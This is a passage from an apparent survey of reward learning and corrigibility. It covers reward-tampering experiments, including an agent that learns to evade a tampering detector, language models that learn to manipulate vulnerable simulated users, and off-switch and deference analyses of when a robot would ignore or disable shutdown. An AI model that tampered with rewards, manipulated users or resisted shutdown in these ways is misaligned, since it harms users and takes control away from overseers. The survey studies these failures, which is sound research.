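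Uesato and colleagues proved that this works in general when tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every question. Their proof doesn't cover an agent that wins approval for one particular action, for example by convincing the owner that pressing the button is fine.

They tested the algorithm in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which Kumar and colleagues had removed the usual secure reward channel. The feedback is represented by the distance between two blocks, which the agent can pick up and move. Moving one block distorts the feedback only until the next reading, while moving the other distorts it permanently. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10.

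Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as involving tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10. They tested approval with Q-learning and with policy gradients, which directly adjust the probability of each action.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
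| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel had no reason to tamper, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. Training on approval, even without decoupling, produced most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. These agents considered only the next answer, so they didn't seek out the blocks, but they grabbed them if they passed by. Decoupling removed most of this remaining tampering.

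The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it. But the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't require anyone to recognise tampering, but it does need a good supervisor, which in these tests was a neural network already trained on the true rewards.

### Later tests

Later researchers have tested several of these ideas separately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, kept the approval and the short horizon but not the separate questions. In one of their gridworlds, an agent is supposed to push a single block into a hole, but it can obstruct the camera and then score twice. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this, but one trained with their method didn't, because it gets no credit for what obstructing the camera makes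 possible later unless the supervisor expects good to come of it. The method gives no protection if the agent can tamper and gain reward in a single step, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the supervisor. The agent also can't learn excellent plans that the supervisor doesn't understand.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had two small language models grade their own work. When the grades determined the reward, the models graded their summaries about 0.92 above the true scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grades had no effect on the reward, the models still graded their summaries about 0.55 too high. Control of the reward therefore explains some of the inflation, and ordinary overconfidence explains the rest.

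*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) builds on the agent that keeps its current function. Its learner checks any experience with a surprising reward before learning from it. The learner simulates some further training with and without the experience, scores both resulting policies by its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In the paper's version of rocks and diamonds, a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10. Over ten runs, the learner did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

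But Opryshko and colleagues first trained their learner in a world without the switch, where it learned that diamonds are good. The agent in the original gridworld started out preferring rocks and needed correction, which is harder for a learner that protects its current values. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a bad starting point can become entrenched. In another of their tests, a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato plant. Their learner avoided the bucket only when they gave it a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort, so here too, protecting the reward function didn't protect its inputs.

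Tampering may do more lasting damage in agents that rewrite their own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions inherit the altered parts, so the damage can accumulate.

### Tampering with a person

When a person gives the feedback, the agent may find it easier to change the person than the reward machinery. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games, which makes the user's wishes easier to predict and satisfy and raises the ratings. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that language models trained on the approval of simulated users reliably learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else,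 so a check on a few typical users could easily miss the manipulation.

Not every change of mind results from tampering, though. Suppose the coating of the heirloom pan is flaking into the food. The robot tells the owner, who decides to throw the pan away. The robot now has one less thing to look after and earns its points more easily, just as it would if it had lied about the coating.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person's preferences when they turn out differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. By this definition, the true warning and the lie both count as influence. An agent could try to respect the preferences its owner would have had without it, much as the counterfactual agent does, but it would then have to disregard the owner's new opinion of the pan. An agent that keeps serving a person's original preferences can also still influence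 them. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he turns out to hate.

They also consider allowing only policies that every possible later version of the person would prefer to inaction. This rules out much manipulation, but it may also rule out the honest warning, because an owner who still loves the pan might prefer hearing nothing to ending the evening without it.

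A more promising test is whether the influence depends on the facts. If the robot would have kept quiet about a pan in good condition, and the owner could check the coating and disagree, then the robot has persuaded the owner. If it wears the owner down with complaints that would have worked against any pan, it has tampered. Telling the truth isn't always enough to pass the test, since a robot could mention every fault in the pans it dislikes and no faults in the others.

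## Uncertainty about the objective

A robot that is unsure whether its owner wants to keep an heirloom pan has a reason to ask. Several researchers hope to make AI systems safer by building in this kind of uncertainty. Whether this works depends on what the system is uncertain about and whether it can still learn the answer.

On the signal reading, the kitchen robot can be unsure only about which points it will receive. If it could predict every button press for the next year, it would have nothing left to learn about its goal. On the evidential reading, it could predict every press and still not know what the owner wants. It might know that the owner never looks in the pan cupboard and will press the button every evening whether or not the pan is there. The presses would carry no information about whether the owner wants the pan there, so the robot would have to learn that some other way.

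### When uncertainty makes no difference

As the lava example showed, doubt alone doesn't make an agent careful. The general result takes only a few lines to prove. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability the agent gives to $\theta$ being the true objective, and let $R(s,a;\theta)$ be the reward under that objective. Suppose that nothing the agent can ever observe bears on $\theta$. Then under any policy $\pi$, each history $h$ has a probability $P(h \mid \pi)$ that doesn't depend on $\theta$, and the expected return is

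$$\sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t;\theta) \;=\; \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\bar R(s,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta) R(s,a;\theta)$ is the average reward function. The two sides differ only in the order of addition. But the right side is the expected return for an agent that is certain $\bar R$ is correct, so the doubtful agent and the certain one rank every policy the same way.

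Suppose the robot thinks binning the pan is worth 10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it can never find out which value is right, it treats binning the pan as worth 2, and bins it.

Uncertainty about the objective changes what an agent does only if the agent can still learn more about that objective, or if its designers have made it averse to risk.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

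In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a game between a human and a robot in which the robot has a reason to keep learning. At each step both choose an action, and the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$. Both receive the same payoff, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The parameter $\theta$ is drawn at the start from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. The robot therefore can't calculate the payoff it is trying to maximise without learning about the human.

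Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. A robot that adopted this function as its own might watch people in the morning and learn to seek coffee for itself. In the cooperative game, its goal is for the human to have coffee.

The game also gives the human a reason to teach. In one example, the human makes some office supplies and then the robot makes more. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each, while the robot can make 90 of either or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the human very slightly prefers staples. If the human makes two staples, worth 1.02, the robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1, the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the human's own items but gains 4.1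 on the robot's.

Once the human's turn is over, the robot learns nothing more and the averaging result applies. If it knows only that $\theta$ lies between 0 and ⅓, with every value equally likely, it acts as if it knew that $\theta$ was ⅙.

Finding good strategies for these games is difficult, and most early work allowed only a few possible objectives. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help a simulated human build structures in the video game Minecraft. The goal was one of about $10^{400}$ possibilities, and only the human could see it. On structures that were not used in training, the assistant contributed about 27% of the goal.

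*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. The human's objective can change every round, and the assistant sees the human's action and then the reward. In the long run, the pair earn on average at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a standard conjecture about computation is false. The guarantee assumes that the assistant's behaviour doesn't affect the human's later objectives.

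### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot of this kind would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Take the pan again. Binning it at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot proposes it to an owner who knows what they want, the owner agrees 60% of the time, so deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. The robot should defer. In general, the advantage of deferring to such an owner over the next best option is

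$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

For the pan, this is 4, the smaller of 6 and 4. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, however confident it is.

The result depends on the owner's choice being informative. If lightning operated the switch and left the robot on half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2. A robot whose only objective is points would also defer if it could learn something about future points from the owner's decision. But if it already has its arm on the button and knows that it can collect a point every evening, it learns nothing useful from seeing the owner reach for the switch, and it would lose points by being shut down.

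Real owners make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$$

This falls below 2 once $e$ passes 0.4. Above that, the robot would still expect binning the pan to be good after the owner said no, so it has no reason to stop when told no.

If the robot gives the action a probability $p$ of being good, acting is worth $20p - 10$ and deferring is worth $10(p-e)$. Deferring is better than acting only when $p < 1-e$, that is, when the robot is less sure of its plan than of the owner's answer.

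| Robot's confidence in the action | Act at once | Defer to an owner who never errs | Defer to an owner who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

A robot should sometimes act without letting a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also model people who err less often when more is at stake, an assumption that favors deference more than a constant error rate does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with a human of limited rationality, a robot will keep its off switch working only if it is uncertain about the objective. The table shows that this uncertainty isn't always enough to make the robot do so.

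A robot can be too uncertain about its objective. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their simulated robot less certain than its evidence warranted, it had a stronger incentive to defer but produced less value, because it was worse at choosing what to propose. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When a refusal doesn't get through

A very small rate of human error can be enough to make an assistant stop deferring. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It believes that the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if she never makes a mistake. Because asking gains at most 0.5, the assistant does better to book without asking if her answers are wrong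 more than about 1.2% of the time.

Neth points out that deferring differs from learning because an agent that defers can't use the information it receives as it likes. With that freedom, an agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs correctly never expects to lose by receiving free information. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, the assistant loses nothing by listening to her, but it will book the hotel whatever she says.

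According to Neth, an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse free information because the information could mislead it. So if designers make a robot risk-averse to keep it cautious, some forms of risk aversion could also make it less willing to ask for information.

A person can also answer correctly and still not convey what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. The target has either both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. The human wants both at the side, but the robot gives this target a probability of only 0.25.

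Suppose the robot assumes that the human acts as if working alone. Someone who wanted both blocks at the side would certainly start at the side, while someone who wanted one in each place would do so half the time. When the human puts a block at the side, the robot's probability for the correct target therefore rises to

$$\frac{0.25 \times 1}{0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4$$

This is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong structure. If the human had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side and completed the same wrong structure. Whenever the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong target, nothing the human does can correct it in time.

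A robot that treats the human's move as a deliberate signal can avoid this problem. If the human starts by putting a block at the side, the robot infers that both blocks belong there, because a human who wanted one in each place would have started on top to make that clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in a class of games where the human loses nothing by sending the signal. They argue that such a robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. But if someone who wants one block in each place starts at the side without meaning it as a signal, the robot can make the same mistake as the one that took an ordinary walker for a teacher.

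### Errors outside the doubt

The robots described so far were uncertain about the thing they could be wrong about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the mistake is in something else. In its example, a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. A safe action is worth 1. But there is a 10% chance that the robot's code contains a sign error, making it calculate $2 + 52\theta$ and get 2 or 54.

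Both of these are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it learns about $\theta$. For the same reason, it ignores an instruction to shut down. In one case in twenty, the code is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the human loses 50. That alone lowers the average result by 2.5, and the human can never gain more than 2. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem.

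If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands, the human can again get a positive result, averaging 0.9. But a faulty robot that can avoid the places where the command works will avoid them. Rewarding shutdown heavily makes even a working robot shut itself down. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would lose by shutting down, the robot is nearly indifferent, so a small gain, such as reusing the switch's parts, is enough to make it avoid shutdown. Carey would like a shutdown module small enough for people to verify, and a robot with no incentive to remove it even if the rest of the robot's code is wrong.

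### Fully updated deference

A robot might let people switch it off because they know more about its objective than it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects, in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, that if the robot can learn the objective by observing people, it may do better to learn everything it can and then pursue the objective on its own. This objection would apply even if nobody made a programming error.

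Suppose the robot is 60% sure about the pan and the owner errs 5% of the time. Deferring is worth 5.5. Disabling the switch, watching the owner for a month until it was certain, and then deciding would be worth 6 minus the value lost by waiting. If that loss is less than 0.5, the robot disables the switch. In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information, but they say that other sources might give a robot an incentive to disable the switch, learn and then decide.

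Designers could not preserve the robot's deference by having it believe that no observation will settle its doubt about the objective. The averaging result would then apply, and the robot would act as if it were certain of the average. For deference to work, the owner's behaviour has to reveal something about the objective, and the more it reveals, the sooner the robot can do without the owner.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The AI has reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but no reason to listen when they object to the paperclips.

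One can reply that the paperclip AI went wrong because it started with a prior that left out everything people actually want. If the prior includes the true objective and the robot interprets its evidence correctly, then once it has learned everything, it refuses shutdown only when shutdown would be a mistake, so an owner who wants good outcomes should welcome the refusal.

I think this reply identifies the fault correctly but gives up much of what made deference attractive. People want an off switch because they may have got the prior wrong. Neth similarly argues that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, but specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that a robot can be unsure which utility function a person has without doubting that the person has one, much like the robot that looked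 for the three flatmates' shared ranking.

A more practical reply is that the robot may take a long time to learn all it can. Until then it will often defer, and researchers can use the time to improve its model of people. This helps if the robot's confidence grows slowly, but a bad prior can make it confident very early, and people watching it defer might not know that it was about to stop deferring.

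### Irreversible acts

If reward signals are only evidence of what is valuable, as de Font-Reaulx argues, an agent may later discover that it misjudged the value of what it was pursuing. This seems to give it a reason to avoid acts it can't undo.

Suppose the rubbish truck comes tonight, so binning the pan is final. If the robot waits a week, at a cost of $c$, it will learn what the owner wants with probability $q$. Waiting is worth

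$$6q + 2(1-q) - c = 2 + 4q - c$$

and binning the pan tonight is worth 2. The robot should wait if $4q > c$. With an even chance of learning the answer, it should accept any cost below 2. If it has no chance of learning, it should bin the pan tonight, however doubtful it is. And if it could get the pan back undamaged next week, it would have no need to wait, because it could correct the mistake later.

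So doubt favours keeping options open only when the agent expects to learn something in time. The same calculation works on the signal reading if 10 and −10 are points that the robot might receive, because a robot that cares only about points also has a reason to wait until it knows which ones it will get. The two readings give different results when the owner will never notice that the pan is missing. The points are then certain, so waiting gains nothing for a robot that wants only points, though a robot that wants to do what the owner wants could still gain by asking.

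An AI also has less reason for caution as its confidence grows. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and knowing the answer first is worth 9.9, so waiting for the answer isn't worthwhile if the delay reduces the value by more than 0.1. Neth describes an AI that is quite confident in a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI also thinks people might misreport their preferences, it may carry out the plan without asking.

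Permanent shutdown is also irreversible, so a robot that keeps its options open because it expects to learn more about its objective has a reason to keep itself running, unless it expects the people who switch it off to do better without it.

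## What counts as learning the reward

Whether a robot should keep deferring to its principal depends on whether it has learned its objective, but people use "learning the reward" to mean three different things. A robot can learn to predict the next reward signal, find a reward function that ranks behaviour as its principal does, or find out what its principal wants.

The kitchen robot may predict every button press and still rank hiding dirty pans in the oven as highly as washing them, even though its owner doesn't. Even a robot that ranks everything it could do in this kitchen exactly as the owner does, with clearing the drain near the top, may not know whether the owner cares about the drain itself or only about the clean evenings that a clear drain makes possible. Once the owner buys a dishwasher and stops using the sink, the robot needs to know which in order to decide whether clearing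 the drain still matters. Conversely, a robot that knew exactly what its owner wanted could still fail to predict what the mouse will do.

### Rewards that the agent never sees

If the owner goes away for a week, a robot that has learned to predict the signal will correctly predict that it will get no points. If it acts only to earn points, it has no reason to clean, but the owner presumably still wants to come home to a clean kitchen.

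Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study a model that Parisi and others introduced in 2024 for cases like this. The environment produces a reward at every step, but a separate process, the *monitor*, determines whether the agent sees it. The agent observes either the true reward or a blank. Its goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r^{E}_t + r^{M}_t\big)\Big]$$

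where $r^E_t$ is the environment's reward, seen or unseen, and $r^M_t$ covers any cost or benefit of the monitoring itself. In their example, a human supervisor who has been giving the rewards leaves the room. The agent sees no more rewards, but its task stays the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes this from the more familiar problem of an agent that can't see the whole state. The robot may have a perfect view of the kitchen and still not see what its work is worth.

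Observing the reward can reduce the total an agent receives. Suppose a clean kitchen gives a reward of 1 and calling the owner in to inspect it subtracts 0.2. A robot that calls every evening gets 0.8 an evening, and one that has stopped calling gets 1. But a robot that never calls may never find out that scrubbing is the job worth doing. In a similar example in *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the best policy is to walk to the rewarding cell without switching the monitor on, but the agent must first switch it on to learn this.

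Some rewards may never be observable. In another example from Kazemipour and colleagues, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see which of the two is on the left. After enough attempts, it assumes the worst about any reward it has never observed and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there. Assuming the worst from the start would discourage the agent from actions whose rewards it could have observed with some effort, so the algorithm also sets aside time to observe whatever rewards it can.

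The model assumes a truthful monitor, which may hide a reward but never alters one. It therefore covers the case of the absent owner but not that of the mouse. It also doesn't help with the pans in the oven, which would still fool the owner.

### Different numbers, same ranking

A reward function can rank behaviour perfectly even when its numbers are very different from the signals a person would send. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for making the kitchen spotless, which ends its work for the day, and no points before that. It wipes the counters in the first step and scrubs everything else in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two steps together earn 0.9.

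Now give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and change the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the potential be 5 when the counters are wiped, and 0 when the kitchen is dirty or spotless.

| Move | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty to wiped | 0 | 0 + 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Wiped to spotless | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
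| Wiped back to dirty | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Wiped, and the robot idles | 0 | 0 + 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 |

The finished job still earns $4.5 + 0.9 \times (-4) = 0.9$, even though the new function seems to punish the robot for finishing. Wiping the counters and dirtying them again earns $4.5 + 0.9 \times (-5) = 0$, and so does wiping them and then idling forever. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change, *potential-based shaping*, never alters which policies are best. The robot gains each state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so over a whole history all the potentials cancel except the starting state's, which is the same whatever the robot does. The people who trained virtual dogs didn't balance their rewards this way, so the dogs could gain reward by walking in circles.

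Many reward functions give the same ranking, so a learner that only has data about the ranking can't tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward function remains with each kind of data, assuming the learner has unlimited data and a correct model of how the person produces it.

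| What the learner has | Changes to the reward function it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Every action that an ideal agent might take in each state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| The choices of someone who errs less often when more is at stake | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average |
| Comparisons of whole histories by someone who errs in this way | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and rewards for moves that can't be reached |
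| Comparisons of short clips by someone who errs in this way | Only rewards for impossible moves |
| Comparisons of short clips by someone who never errs | At least rescaling, and in some environments almost any change that keeps individual rewards in order |

People's choices reveal more about how strongly they prefer one option if they sometimes make mistakes. Under the usual formula for such mistakes, someone who picks A over B 73% of the time values A 1 unit more than B. Someone who never makes mistakes would always pick A, whether they valued it 1 unit more or 1,000. Mistakes only help in this way if they follow the formula, and real ones may not.

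### The same reward function in a new house

Most of these ambiguities don't matter for a robot that stays in one kitchen, because the same behaviour is optimal under all the remaining reward functions. They start to matter when the consequences of actions change.

Suppose descaling the kettle works half the time, and the owner values success at 2 and failure at 0, so an attempt is worth 1 on average. A robot that learns only from watching the owner could conclude that success is worth −12.75 and failure 14.75, because these values also average 1 and would lead the owner to act the same way. Then the owner moves to a house where descaling works nine times out of ten. An attempt is now worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, but the robot calculates $0.9 \times (-12.75) + 0.1 \times 14.75 = -10$.

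Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number in place of −10, for every action whose consequences have changed. A sensible learning algorithm would be unlikely to pick such strange values, but the data would not rule them out. The result also requires a reward function that can depend on how an action turns out. Comparisons of short clips would prevent this mistake, because the owner could directly compare a clean kettle with a scaly one.

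Another remedy is to watch the person in more than one environment. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024), an expert walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze the expert visits the same goal every time, so the learner never finds out about the other two. The paper's learner chooses the next maze, looking for the one where it expects to lose the most reward by acting on its current beliefs. In the paper's illustration, it found all the goals and most of the lava after three mazes. The paper also cites proofs that, under certain conditions, watching experts in different environments reveals the true reward function up to a constant.

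### What people compare

All of this assumes that the learner knows what people are judging. When researchers learn a reward function from people's comparisons of short clips, they usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

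$$V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a situation if everything goes as well as possible from there.

Suppose the robot loses a point for every minute until the kitchen is clean, and it is five minutes from finishing. In one clip it works for two minutes, which leaves three minutes of work. In the other it makes a mess for two minutes, which leaves seven. Both clips have a partial return of −2. The regret is $-5 - (-2-3) = 0$ for the first clip and $-5 - (-2-7) = 4$ for the second. Most people would presumably prefer the first clip.

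To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van makes a delivery, with every reward expressed in dollars, and then asked them to compare clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each model by its average loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the choices people made. Guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, which correspond to giving a typical choice a probability of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Learning with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when the samples of these preferences were small, though both models always led to it when the samples were large.

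A more basic weakness of the partial-return model is that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, since both returns change by the same amount. But when a task's length can vary, that constant can determine whether the robot hurries to finish or never finishes. If people judged clips by partial return, a learner could not infer from their comparisons which behavior they wanted. It could if they judged by regret, and Knox and colleagues proved that regret-based comparisons always identify the best policies given unlimited data.

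*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return, the learner recovers the advantage of each action over the best one available and treats it as the reward. This does little harm, because the best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so a robot that maximizes total advantage still chooses the best actions. The advantage is also the true reward shaped with $V^*$ as the potential.

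In practice the learned numbers are slightly wrong. If some loop of actions adds up to more than zero, the robot can repeat it forever, and if every loop adds up to less than zero, the robot will end the task even when it shouldn't. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations to compare adding up the learned numbers as rewards with taking the action that has the highest number. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the researchers could predict which use did better from the total around the best loop and whether the task was one that should end. Adding clips that continue after the end of the task, with a reward of zero, brought the numbers closer to true advantages but didn't remove the problem.

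Their analysis also helps make sense of how developers trained early chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developers learned a score from people's comparisons of replies, then trained the model to get the highest score for each reply without counting the rest of the conversation. There is no clear reason to ignore later turns if the score is a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already takes those turns into account.

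### Means mistaken for ends

Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may love ice cream and be eating vegetables for her health. In the first case her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses this example to introduce a learner that gives a means some of the reward that belongs to the end. If $r$ is the true reward and $V^*$ the long-run value of each state, then, apart from rescaling and adding a constant, the learned reward is

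$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V^*$$

where $\beta$ measures the degree of confusion.

Even a small $\beta$ can lead to the worst possible behaviour. The paper proves this with a three-state example, which might look like this in the kitchen. On ordinary evenings the reward is 0. The robot can invite the owner's friends to dinner, but they accept only one evening in a hundred. Preparing the dinner takes an evening and wrecks the kitchen, for a reward of −1. The dinner gives a reward of 20, and then ordinary evenings resume. A full cycle takes 102 evenings on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 an evening.

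The robot can also keep preparing indefinitely. Suppose it has learned that an evening of preparation is worth 1 instead of −1. This is a small bonus compared with the dinner, but endless preparation now seems to earn 1 an evening, while holding dinners seems to earn only $21/102 \approx 0.21$. So the robot prepares forever, and the owner gets −1 every evening. The theorem covers any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, if the dinner is valuable and rare enough.

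Mistaking advantage for reward also puts long-run value into the reward, but it has been found to do little harm. The difference lies in what happens when the robot leaves a state or stays in it. Shaping would reward the robot for starting to prepare, but a second evening of preparation would earn no bonus, because the bonus for arriving and the penalty for leaving would cancel. The learner in the theorem attaches rewards to states alone, so it gives the robot the bonus again every evening it prepares.

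Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives an example from an early experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. A program trained on people's comparisons of clips climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped there. People had presumably preferred clips of climbing because climbing leads to the key. Van Roy describes a model that addresses this by scoring each clip as its partial return plus the value of the state where it ends, and learning reward and value separately.

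### Preferences and irrationality

To separate Alice's ends from her means, the assistant has to know what she believes about vegetables and how well she plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a learner could work this out from her behaviour as well. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. The learner knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for pairs with

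$$p(R) = \pi$$

For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any preferences. For example, an owner's good care of an heirloom pan is compatible even with wanting to ruin it.

| What the owner wants | How the owner decides | What the owner does |
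|---|---|---|
| To keep the pan | Takes the best action | Looks after it |
| To be rid of the pan | Takes the worst action | Looks after it |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Looks after it |

More kitchens won't help here, although they helped with the kettle, because someone with reversed preferences who always takes the worst action by those preferences behaves like the ordinary owner in every possible kitchen.

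Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds only a few symbols, so the owner who wants to be rid of the pan and always does the worst thing is about as simple to describe as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations are probably simpler than the true one. Any pair that fits the policy must contain enough information to reproduce it, and the pair "wants nothing, follows this policy" contains little else. A realistic account would need much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what this person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect with wine.

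As Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, the argument that realistic accounts are complicated is informal. Program length also depends on the programming language. But the reversed pair alone causes a problem in any language where it is easy to put a minus sign in front of something.

Nobody would take the reversed owner seriously, but that judgement rests on an assumption about people that didn't come from watching the owner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. They infer that people must share many of them, since we constantly judge what others want and often agree. Asking the owner doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it the robot has to assume that what people say they want is usually what they do want.

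This assumption is harmless for the pan. It is harder to choose an assumption for an owner who leaves the washing-up every night and regrets it at breakfast. The owner may prefer to rest in the evening, or may want the dishes done and keep putting it off. A robot that nags would be a nuisance in the first case and a help in the second. People disagree about such cases. In experiments that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people disagreed about which of two choices was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The theorem is therefore most of a problem where people would also have trouble saying what someone really wants.

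### The likelihood that no data supplies

A robot that treats reward as evidence has the same problem. It needs a likelihood, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it cannot learn one from data inside the model, because it never observes the true reward.

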